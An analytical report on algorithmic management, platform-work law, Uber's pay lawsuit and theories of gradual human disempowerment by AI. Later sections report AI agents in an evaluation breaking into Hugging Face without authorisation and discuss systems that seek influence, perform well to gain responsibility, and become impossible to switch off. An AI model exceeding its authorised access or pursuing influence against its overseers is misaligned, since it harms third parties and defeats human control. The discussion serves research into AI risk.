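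The requirement for a human decision probably does not cover ordinary pay offers. It applies to decisions as harmful as a suspension, and one badly paid trip is unlikely to count. Platforms will have to explain how their software sets pay, but they can keep using it to do so.

Less prominent provisions may matter more for workers' bargaining power. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change these systems, and the larger ones must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. They must also provide private channels for workers to contact each other. Drivers who get different offers and never meet could use these channels to compare their pay or plan a strike.

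### Four states by the deadline

A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their government has written it into national law. Governments had until 2 December 2026 to do this. Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania then became the fourth of the 27 member states to do so, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian report based on an EUobserver survey.

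The count slightly understates how common protection is. Spain introduced its own presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium did so in 2023, as Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* points out. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive.

Germany had not published a draft. dpa-AFX's *Keine Verbesserung für Lieferfahrer* (2026) quotes the labour ministry as saying that ministers were still coordinating and that a draft would appear soon. Poland published a draft in August, and it drew more than 700 comments. Interia's *Minął unijny termin. Polsce grożą dotkliwe kary*, an opinion piece critical of the government, says the ministry could not say when it would send the draft to the cabinet. The Polish government estimates that at least 300,000 people are waiting for the presumption to apply, while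 employers put the number as high as 719,000.

A country that meets the deadline may still change little. Estonia chose the minimum version. In July, Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing and delivery company, welcomed the draft because its drivers would remain independent contractors, according to dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026). Kaire Holts, who researches platform work at Tallinn University of Technology, told ERR News that one Estonian platform had lobbied very strongly and that workers' representatives seemed to be absent from the talks (*How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?*).

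Poland's bill is much stronger than Estonia's weak law, but it has not yet passed. It would let labour inspectors open cases themselves and reclassify workers, as Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) explains. A courier would then not have to risk her account by suing.

The European Commission can take governments to court for missing the deadline, and in 2025 judges fined Germany €34 million for implementing a different directive late. Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in case the EU weakens the rules first. Employers' groups have already asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the rules.

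### Cost and flexibility

Platforms say that employment would take away the freedom that attracts people to this work. Drivers can choose their hours and work for rival apps at the same time. Holts provides some support for this, reporting that about 70% of platform workers in Estonia also have a salaried job. The Commission estimates that about one in five platform workers in the EU is wrongly classed as self-employed, which implies that most are classed correctly.

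Some people depend on the apps much more. Of the 55,000 or so Estonians who do platform work each week, nearly 14,000 work at least 50 hours. Human Rights Watch cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, who worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. People who have to work those hours to get by benefit less from flexibility.

If courts reclassify a platform's workers, the platform may owe holiday pay, social security contributions and tax for all of them. Wolt, a delivery company, warned against national governments adding requirements, which it called an unjustified administrative burden. Platforms would probably raise prices to cover some of these costs, or offer work to fewer people.

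Having fewer workers might be part of the remedy, though. If Uber had to pay drivers for waiting time, its managers would have a reason to limit how many sign up. That requirement would change Uber's behaviour more than any explanation of its software. The directive leaves pay for waiting time largely to national law, and Human Rights Watch is urging governments to guarantee pay for all time worked, including waits.

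### Limits in warehouses

The directive does not cover Amazon's warehouse staff, who are ordinary employees. In the United States, a California law in force since January 2022 makes large warehouse employers, including Amazon, tell workers their quotas in writing. It also bans quotas that stop people from taking breaks or using the toilet. New York, Washington, Minnesota and Oregon have since passed similar laws.

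In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed, repeating that it has no fixed quotas. It could comply with the notice requirement just by telling each picker in writing that the quota is, say, 300 items an hour. California's ban on quotas that prevent breaks could slow the work itself, but enforcing it requires proof that a worker missed a break because of the quota and not by choice. The fine is therefore not evidence that anyone now works more slowly or gets injured less often.

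In December 2023 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, mainly over the data from workers' scanners. The system flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, or who stopped scanning for ten minutes. The CNIL thought such precise timing could force workers to justify every short pause. Amazon said its systems were standard in the industry and necessary for safety and efficiency, and appealed to France's highest administrative court.

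A privacy ruling can limit the data a company collects without reducing the amount of work it demands. An article in Social Europe points out that, under EU law generally, a system may satisfy data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets. It argues that unions should be able to bargain over the software itself, because telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence. It cites an OECD experiment at three German manufacturers, in which workers and managers produced designs they expected to improve jobs while keeping the productivity gains.

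The European Commission plans to extend rules on algorithmic management to ordinary workplaces through a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers until 28 September 2026 on ideas including transparency about automated decisions and limits on excessive monitoring, according to The Brussels Times' *Labour exploitation and AI oversight targeted in EU’s push*. At the end of November, the commissioner responsible, Roxana Mînzatu, still hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, which took more than two years for the Platform Work Directive.

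### Attempts to change how Uber sets pay

Drivers have sometimes raised their pay within minutes. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. Uber's software detected a shortage of cars and raised fares, and the drivers then logged back on to take rides at the higher fares.

The trick worked because Uber still needed drivers as a group, but they had to repeat it for each wave of passengers, and Uber's pricing rules stayed the same. Dynamic pay also makes the trick less reliable, since a higher fare no longer guarantees the driver higher pay.

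On 2 September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in Britain and six EU countries. It argues that Uber's systems for setting pay and allocating trips make automated decisions that the GDPR forbids. It seeks compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. Reports of the number of drivers range from several thousand to the 241,000 given in 24 Chasa's *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията*.

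The claim mainly alleges that Uber uses each driver's history to predict the lowest pay the driver would accept, so two drivers could get different offers for the same trip. Uber says it bases prices on the trip, not on the driver's behaviour. In 2024 its chief executive spoke of finding "the right price" for "the right driver", which seems to conflict with this, although he may have meant which trips drivers are offered rather than how much they earn from each. The court could order Uber to disclose enough to settle the question.

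Oxera, a consultancy hired by the claimants, estimated that 66.7% of British drivers had lost an average of £5,337 a year and 48% of Dutch drivers an average of €7,508, according to ECO's *Motoristas movem ação contra a Uber por violação de dados e remunerações* (2026). The averages cover only drivers who lost money. Many headlines did not give both the shares and the amounts.

Uber "categorically" rejected the allegations. It told the news agency AFP that drivers are free to refuse any trip, see the destination and their pay beforehand, and receive the great majority of what passengers spend. It also said its share had remained stable. The Oxford audit found that a stable average can hide large differences between trips. Drivers can refuse trips, but that protects them less when another driver will accept the same price.

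The order the claimants want would require Uber to change how it calculates pay across much of Europe. An award of compensation alone might let Uber keep its formula and recover the expense from fares.

### Feeds and younger users

Social media users have won the right to choose a feed with a different ranking objective. Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer one that does not rely on profiling the user. Getting people to use such a feed is harder. Even on X, which shows its chronological feed in a separate tab, most participants in the 2023 experiment had kept the ranked default.

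A platform can also make it inconvenient to opt out of a profiled feed. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court found that both apps returned users to the profiled feed when they reopened them. The court ordered Meta to remember users' choice. The ruling improved what users who had already opted out saw every day, but changed nothing for the majority who never open the settings.

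Age limits apply regardless of what users choose. In December 2025 Australia began requiring major platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This is a large change in the companies' behaviour, but it is weaker evidence of a change in children's behaviour, because one child may have several accounts, open a new one with a false age, or watch videos without logging in. The feeds still have the same objective for everyone aged 16 or over.

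American plaintiffs have instead sued over the design of the apps. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted as a child. The companies deny that their products caused her problems, and that sum is too small to make either company redesign a feed. But thousands of similar claims are pending, and if juries kept reaching the same verdict, features such as endless scrolling could cost more in damages than they earn in advertising.

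The European Commission can directly order a company to redesign its product. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law, and suggested changes to the app's endless scrolling, screen-time breaks and recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding. A binding order to make such changes would alter the app for everyone, including people who have never complained.

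### Prices set for one customer

Since 2022, EU rules have required shops that personalise prices to tell customers they do so. New York has required a similar notice since November 2025, after a federal judge rejected a retailers' association's claim that the law violated its members' freedom of speech. Retailers argue that they often use personal data to give discounts, and that an alarming notice could make customers distrust a good offer. The notices don't limit prices or show what other customers paid, but a shopper who sees one can compare prices elsewhere.

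Publicity achieved more at Instacart, an American grocery delivery company. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative published an investigation in which volunteers put the same goods in their online baskets at the same time. Some prices differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said the differences came from random tests and not from personal data, but it ended the tests later that month.

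Shoppers got Instacart to withdraw a pricing system within weeks, without a court ruling. They could easily shop elsewhere, and Instacart could give up its pricing tests without changing the rest of its business. Uber would find dynamic pay much harder to abandon, because it uses the system to price millions of trips.

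## Who holds the power that the algorithms exercise

Instacart could end its price tests within weeks because its own managers had started them and still controlled them. The nine cases, from Uber's drivers to language models, differ in how easily anyone could do the same.

| Case | Who sets the objective | Who or what makes the individual decision | Whom the system still needs | What those affected have changed |
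|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber and Amazon's warehouses | Company managers | Mostly software | Drivers and pickers, as a group | Access to records and some reviews, but not the pay formula |
| Share trading | Trading firms and investors, under exchange rules | Software, for most prices and timing | Investors with money | Regulators added automatic halts, but the speed race goes on |
| Ranked feeds | Platform managers | A model trained on users' behaviour | Users and advertisers | A right to opt out, which few use |
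| Platform rankings | Amazon, Google and YouTube | Software | Sellers, publishers and creators, as a group | EU law probably reduced Amazon's favouring of its own brands |
| Hiring | Employers and their suppliers | Recruiters, often from a ranked list | Workers, but no particular applicant | Little so far |
| Credit, insurance and renting | Lenders, insurers, landlords and scoring companies | A score, or staff who follow one | Customers, but few of those refused | New rules in Germany and one American settlement |
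| Advertising | Advertisers | Bidding software | People who buy things | Advertisers cut spending on slideshow sites |
| Navigation | App companies | Drivers, who mostly follow the app | Drivers | Austria made apps respect detour bans |
| Language models | Users, within limits the developer sets | Users or, increasingly, agents | People who understand the task | Users can still stop, if they keep their skills |

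In every case, identifiable people or companies choose the objective, even where software makes nearly all the individual decisions. That leaves three accounts of who holds the power. Some people may have lost it to others. Nobody may hold it, because competition or a badly chosen measure limits what the owners can do too. Or it may be passing to the AI systems.

### From drivers to Uber

The evidence that power is shifting between people is strongest in the workplace. For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) studied Uber drivers for nine months. They collected about 1,350 items, mostly from online forums, and interviewed seven drivers in depth. People who post on such forums may be unhappier than most drivers, but the app's design affected every driver who used it.

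At that time a driver had about 15 seconds to accept a request, without seeing the destination or the fare, and so bore the risk of a long drive to a short trip. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver with at most $3.20 before fuel. Uber could also change its rates at any time, while its contract let drivers negotiate a lower fare but not a higher one. Uber says drivers now see the destination and their pay in advance. But they no longer see what the passenger paid.

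Passengers gained some power too, because Uber relied heavily on their ratings to supervise drivers. A driver whose average fell below about 4.6 out of 5 could lose their account. But passengers could not rate Uber separately, so a driver might get a lower rating because of a fare that Uber had set.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) places such systems in a longer history, starting from Richard Edwards's 1979 account of the workplace as "contested terrain", where employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers, and workers resist. Factories controlled workers partly through the speed of the assembly line, and large firms later relied on job descriptions, rules and promotions. Algorithms serve the same purposes, but they can react at once, record more and be harder to understand than these earlier methods.

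Kellogg and colleagues identify six methods employers use to control workers through algorithms, and Uber has used all six in its app. It restricts what drivers know, recommends where they should go, records their trips, and has passengers rate them. It rewards some drivers with guaranteed hourly pay and replaces others by closing their accounts.

This framework explains Uber and Amazon's warehouses well. But it is mainly about employers and workers, so it is poorly suited to finding cases where the employer has also lost control.

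Owners sometimes deny that they hold any power. Uber's founder, Travis Kalanick, said in 2013, "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber's software estimated the state of the market, and the company described its forecasts of demand in much the same language as its measurements. One driver waited half an hour in an area marked for higher fares without getting a request. Ferrari and Graham argue that platforms govern workers both through their systems and through the way they talk about them. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* compares algorithms with government offices and argues that the people behind an algorithm are much harder to see than the officials who used to do the sorting. Managers still hold power when nobody can see them, so such denials are weak evidence that nobody is in charge.

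### Competition and bad measures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a better argument that nobody holds the power. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether he got it right. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

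One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year and victims report 60% of them. Better patrols that prevent 100 crimes would cut reports from 600 to 540. A longer reporting form that discourages victims, so that only half of them report, would cut reports to 500. Software that minimises reports would therefore select the longer form, even though it prevents no crime.

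People can correct such mistakes at first, by choosing a better measure or banning the worst abuses. Christiano worries that the systems will become too complex for people to correct unaided. People would then automate the corrections too, using software that also pursues something measurable. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

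*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* doubts that this is likely enough to worry about. Its summary identifies a key premise, that the gap between the two kinds of goal is much larger for machine learning than for people and the institutions they have built. Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's essay. He thought people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as click-maximising feeds, so he expected either a recovery or a nearly total loss of control rather than a long decline. Earlier in the same exchange, Christiano had said his median expectation was that people would get AI to follow their intentions well enough to avoid catastrophe.

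The slideshow sites in advertising fit Christiano's point about measures, but advertisers were able to correct that mistake themselves.

Competition constrains the companies in trading and navigation. No trading firm can end the race for stale quotes alone, and an app that hid village shortcuts could lose its users. But an exchange could match its orders in batches, and Austria's parliament bound all the navigation companies at once. So "nobody can act" is a fair description of the competitors, but not of the people who write their rules. It is a poor description of Amazon's warehouses, because the company's leaders turned down a slower pace that they could probably have afforded.

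Christiano's argument is therefore strongest where countries compete with each other, because no parliament can bind them all.

### The right to decide and the actual decision

An owner can also lose control while keeping every legal right to it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over some of a company's most important decisions, but often have little influence on what its board does.

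In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose between projects that look alike until someone investigates them. With probability E, the boss learns what each project is worth and picks her favourite. If she learns nothing but the subordinate has found his own favourite, which happens with probability e, she approves it, because a blind choice might be far worse. Her expected gain is:

gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort

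B is the value to the superior of her favourite project. The subordinate's favourite project gives her α × B on average, where α, which is at most 1, measures how well their aims match. The subordinate has real authority in (1 − E) × e of cases.

In the next example, a company's owner takes the boss's place and software takes the subordinate's. The figures below are invented. They cover 100 decisions, each worth £1 to the owner if she gets her favourite option, and subtract nothing for her effort.

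| | Attentive owner | Overloaded owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she knows the best option (E) | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that the software finds its favourite (e) | 50% | 90% |
| Decisions she really makes | 60 | 10 |
| Decisions the software really makes | 20 | 81 |
| No decision | 20 | 9 |
| Her gain if their aims match closely (α = 0.9) | £78.00 | £82.90 |
| Her gain if their aims drift apart (α = 0.3) | £66.00 | £34.30 |

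While the aims match closely, the overloaded owner earns more and works less, so she has good reason to stop checking. If the aims later diverge, she loses more than half of her gain. She may not notice for some time, because she understands only ten of the 100 decisions well enough to judge them.

Aghion and Tirole show that real authority tends to move to the subordinate when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A recruiter with 400 applications is overloaded, and so is a programmer who has already answered 50 permission requests. Good performance measures can have the same effect, because a boss who can reward results has less reason to supervise. Advertisers who trusted their reports on ad visibility had little reason to look at the websites where the ads ran.

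The boss may also let the subordinate go ahead but keep the right to stop him later at a cost. If stopping a project costs £50,000, she will tolerate any smaller loss. A company that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work faces a higher cost of going back, so it will tolerate worse results from its software before it intervenes.

The comparison with software has limits. In the model, delegation helps partly because subordinates try harder when the boss interferes less, but this does not apply to a scoring program. More importantly, people built the program. A landlord's agent in Massachusetts could not override SafeRent's score, an example of what *Algorithmic Management* calls "full" algorithmic management, in which human managers cannot intervene. But the real authority had passed largely to the people at SafeRent, the company that designed the score.

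### What a transfer to AI would require

AI itself would hold the power only if the software pursued goals its owners had not chosen, or if they came to depend on it too much to switch it off.

A system can find an unexpected method without having a goal of its own. In simulations by Dou and colleagues, trading programs learned to trade less aggressively without being told to, but they were still pursuing the profit they had been built to earn. Christiano describes a worse possibility, in which training produces a system that seeks influence for its own ends. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such a system would have a reason to perform well because people give more responsibility to systems that seem useful. He did not claim to know how often this would happen.

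In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had not authorised the attack and contained the agents after discovering what they had done, so the incident is evidence that software can exceed its owner's instructions, but not that it can keep control.

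Christiano described the other condition in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. In his account, people eventually can't reverse the changes because almost all the actors in the world, largely AI systems, oppose doing so. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to have a similar effect. They treat the concentration of power in a few people and its transfer to AI as separate possibilities.

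Power would pass to AI only if people depended on a system too much to switch it off and the system also had real authority over important choices. A city can't do without its water pumps, for example, but they have no authority over how it is run. Stock exchanges already depend on software that nobody could replace by hand, but people still write the exchanges' rules. Language-model agents make a wider range of choices, including some of the planning, but most firms could still cancel their subscriptions.

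### Rule by algorithm

People can lose power without anyone else gaining the same amount. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He explicitly does not mean machines seizing power, and he thinks such systems can have many good qualities.

Danaher adapts an argument by the philosopher David Estlund about rule by experts. If good results make a government's decisions legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, there is a case for giving those people the authority. Danaher applies this to algorithms. Suppose a tax office's software finds more fraud than its inspectors do, but nobody can follow how it works. The office has a good reason to keep the software, but the people under investigation cannot understand or properly contest the decision to investigate them. Having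 an inspector approve each case adds little protection if she can't follow the reasoning either. Danaher doubts that people can resist such systems, or adapt to them, without giving up other things they value.

He distinguishes this opacity from the secret collection of data, which helps explain why disclosure sometimes achieves little. Publishing X's code did not make its model's predictions understandable. SCHUFA, however, designed a simpler score with public criteria, so some opacity is a company's choice, and a parliament or a court can act against it.

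### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system's power depends on what people permit it to do as well as on its capability, so more capable AI need not end up in control. They expect AI to spread over decades, as fast as organisations can change, and human work to consist increasingly of specifying and supervising what AI does. People can supervise a system without approving every step, since engineers can limit its access, monitor it and build in automatic cut-offs, as stock exchanges have done.

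They also think that badly controlled AI will often make too many mistakes to be worth buying. The table of cases mostly supports them, since people still set the objective in every case. Their view does not depend on power being fairly distributed today, and they count growing inequality and concentrated power among AI's real risks.

Their point about mistakes is more convincing when the owner pays for them, as advertisers did on slideshow sites, than when someone else does. An insurer whose software ends nursing-home stays too early saves money unless the patients appeal, and according to the families suing UnitedHealth, very few do.

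## What present cases can and cannot show about the future

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI, while Kulveit and colleagues fear that people will lose it. Yet both groups would expect a company like Uber to let software set its drivers' pay. A present case helps decide between the two views only if it is more likely under one than the other.

Some writers treat present harm as direct evidence that people will lose influence in the future. *Memetic Capture*, for example, cites the effects of recommendation algorithms as evidence that cultural disempowerment is "not a speculative future". This argument assumes that people have already lost influence in the present case, that software caused the loss, and that the case is typical. It also assumes that the feared future loss would happen through the same mechanism and that nobody will stop it as AI improves.

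### One word for several losses

*Human empowerment in an AI society*, an online essay, applies "disempowerment" to people under an authoritarian regime, to countries stuck in an arms race that none of them wanted, and to human ideas and culture that no longer shape the future. These are all serious losses, but evidence of one is not evidence of another. When Uber closes a driver's account, its managers still have the influence that the driver lacks, whereas nobody in the arms race has that influence.

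A loss of influence can also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates effective human influence from 0 to 1, and a low score applies only to the time of the assessment. A city's drivers might score 0.2 this year and 0.6 after winning a court case.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence over the economy and the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. In the relative kind, crime might fall and public services might improve, so harm is a poor sign of lost influence. A warehouse picker with a sore back can still join a strike that stops deliveries, while someone living comfortably on state payments may have no comparable way to exert pressure.

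### How harmful cases get chosen

Much of the evidence about Uber, Amazon and SCHUFA started with complaints. It can show that a harm is real and how it works, but not how common it is. Suppose 1,000 firms start using software to schedule their staff, and 50 of them do serious harm with it. If journalists and researchers publish investigations of 40 of those 50 firms and ten of the others, 80% of the published cases will involve serious harm, although only 5% of all the firms caused it.

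*Who's in Charge?* largely avoided this problem by sampling ordinary conversations with Claude instead of starting from complaints. It could therefore show how rare severe cases were, which nobody could have worked out from news stories about chatbots encouraging people's delusions.

The selection of cases can also hide harm. A job applicant ranked 300th by software never learns why she heard nothing back, so she has little to report. If people lost influence without noticing, they would likewise leave few complaints to study.

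Campaigners also have a reason to emphasize vivid present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. Emphasizing such harms may be a good way to get attention, but it could tempt people to describe them as the start of a catastrophe whether or not they are.

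### Software compared with clerks and monopolies

A harmful decision by software counts against automation only if people would have decided better. Boston's human mortgage lenders, for example, did not set a high standard for software to meet. Many studies of biased software do not compare its decisions with those people would have made.

Comparing the fairness or error rates of programs and people doesn't measure how much an institution depends on people. An insurer's program could make fairer decisions than its case managers and still free the insurer from needing their agreement, which is the change that matters for the gradual disempowerment argument.

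Monopoly and weak labour law explain some of the cases better than software does. Amazon first restricted its sellers' prices on other sites by contract and later, according to the FTC, by software, so its power to do so came mainly from its market share. A law requiring Uber to pay drivers for waiting time could shrink its surplus of drivers without changing its dispatch software. Companies also distorted politics long before they had AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of lobbying and marketing.

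These explanations are partly compatible with gradual disempowerment, though. Employers have to pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human staff, but face few equivalent costs for AI. Kulveit and colleagues think this gap will encourage firms to replace people. If they are right, stronger labour law could protect today's drivers but also lead firms to buy robotaxis sooner.

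### From systems that need people to systems that don't

The argument is usually weakest when it moves from institutions that still need people to institutions that no longer do. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century. In that time, firms adopted assembly lines, computers and the internet. That trend alone would suggest that people will remain necessary.

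Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder ones too. That is a reasonable argument, but it limits the evidence they can use. If advanced AI would be unlike all earlier technology, we can't learn much about it from the record of a pricing formula or a ranked feed.

Oil states may be a better guide to the future than Uber. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue more than on taxes from their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the elite and the army. The mechanism is close to the one feared from AI, because the state depends less on its citizens' work. The comparison is limited because these governments still need human soldiers and officials.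 Norway was also a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state becomes somewhat less dependent on its citizens.

### How far the evidence should move anyone

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Let H be the hypothesis that present forms of automation will lead to structural disempowerment, and E an observation. Then:

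P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose someone gives H a 20% chance of being true, then learns that a large company uses software to press its workers harder. She thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing this if H is true and an 80% chance if it is false. The second figure is high because companies did the same with stopwatches.

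If 20 of 100 possible worlds are heading for disempowerment, she would see such a company in 18 of those 20 and in 64 of the other 80. Seeing one therefore raises her chance of being in a world heading for disempowerment from 20% to 22% (18 out of 82). The news barely changes her forecast, though it may be a good reason to support the workers.

Now suppose she learns that an industry has replaced nearly all its staff and openly defies a new law, and that the government gives way because the country can't do without the industry's software. If this has a 50% chance of happening under H and a 10% chance under its rival, she would see it in 10 of the 20 worlds where H is true and 8 of the 80 where its rival is true. Her estimate of the probability of H rises to 10 out of 18, or 56%.

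More cases of the first kind add less evidence than they seem to. Nine of them would raise a probability from 20% to 42% if they were independent. But most have the same causes, such as cheap software and managers who want to cut costs, so anyone who has seen two or three should already expect the rest.

If she does not see the industry that defies the law, her estimate would fall to 12%, provided the chances above apply to the period she has watched. They hardly apply to 2026, because few industries could run without staff then even if H is true. The lack of such a case so far is therefore only weak evidence against H.

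### Mistakes that reassure

People have often forced companies and governments to correct a technology's effects, but they did so when their labour was needed. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He expects stronger resistance in future, partly because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising. But the studios still needed writers in 2023. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could help a state predict and suppress protests, which would also weaken protest as a last resort.

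Jedlička also doubts that the same loss would happen everywhere, because the European Union, the United States and China have such different institutions. A country that kept people in charge could serve as an example to the others. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that if cautious countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least influence. Who is right depends largely on how much growth a country would lose by keeping people involved, which nobody knows yet.

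Small effects today can be falsely reassuring, because they do not limit how large later effects can be. Suppose a port needs ten kinds of worker, and any one group can close it by going on strike. If the owners automate every job except crane driving, a researcher who measured the effect of strikes would find no change, because the crane drivers can still shut the port. When the owners automate the cranes too, the workers lose that power all at once.

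Someone could abuse this reasoning to predict disaster however reassuring the evidence looked. The researcher could avoid this problem by counting the groups that can still close the port. That number would have fallen from ten to one while strikes seemed as effective as ever.

### Harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives present harms a different role. She contrasts a decisive catastrophe, which an extremely capable AI causes abruptly, with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

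Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content and surveillance have destroyed trust, and criminals can break into household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Modest damage to several safeguards could together make a disaster much more likely. Suppose a blackout becomes a disaster only if emergency generators, public warnings and the police all fail. If each fails 10% of the time, independently of the others, all three fail in one blackout out of 1,000. Raising each failure rate to 30% increases that to 27 out of 1,000.

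Kasirzadeh argues that a present harm can contribute to catastrophe even if it works by a different mechanism from gradual disempowerment. A social media feed that makes people distrust each other would matter because it weakens their response to the next crisis, even though the platform still needs its users. She therefore rejects a sharp division between social and existential risks, and wants bodies that monitor different sectors to share data on how harms combine.

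One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread fast, but most economies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh also compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually. The comparison is limited because nobody can say how much a biased credit score weakens society, whereas scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. She acknowledges that researchers still need ways to calculate how the risks combine and to recognise dangerous thresholds. Some shocks also leave a system stronger, as when American exchanges added automatic trading halts after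 the 2010 Flash Crash.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

A present harm can deserve attention even if it foreshadows nothing. If the £22 that Uber paid Khurram was unfair, it was unfair whether or not machines later run the economy. Some people who hold this view also want less discussion of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged serious discussion of actual risks instead.

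Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this complaint in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were half American and half British. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about immediate harms such as bias, and another read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in one newspaper's style, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

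Reading about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group in the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses, this fell just short of the usual standard for significance. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

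The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in taking the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments measured people's opinions after they read a few headlines, but critics also worry about how legislators spend their time and where research money goes. A minister could care equally about both problems and still have time for only one bill. Hoes concluded more cautiously in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones.

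### Measures of human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures that could help tell the hypotheses apart. In the economy, they would track the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the scale of unsupervised AI spending, and AI's share of national income, counted separately from labour and capital. For culture, they suggest measuring the amount of widely consumed material that AI creates and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. Their political measures include AI's role in lawmaking and the security forces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand the laws.

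Measuring how much people delegate to AI wouldn't be enough to show whether they are losing power. Suppose a retailer's AI spends £1 million a month on stock without anyone approving the orders. If the owner can halve the budget tomorrow or go back to a human buyer, she is still in control. 80,000 Hours describes a more worrying possibility, in which a board overrules its AI and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. Researchers therefore also need to observe what happens when people try to change course.

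| What to measure | Sign that people are losing control | Sign that they are keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Boards that overrule the AI soon have to give in | Boards overrule it and their companies do well |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Owners can't cut it without ruining the business | Owners change the budgets freely |
| Labour's share of national income | It falls for years and strikes stop working | It stays near 60%, or strikes still win concessions when it falls |
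| AI's role in government | Elections change the ministers but not what the systems do | New ministers change the systems |
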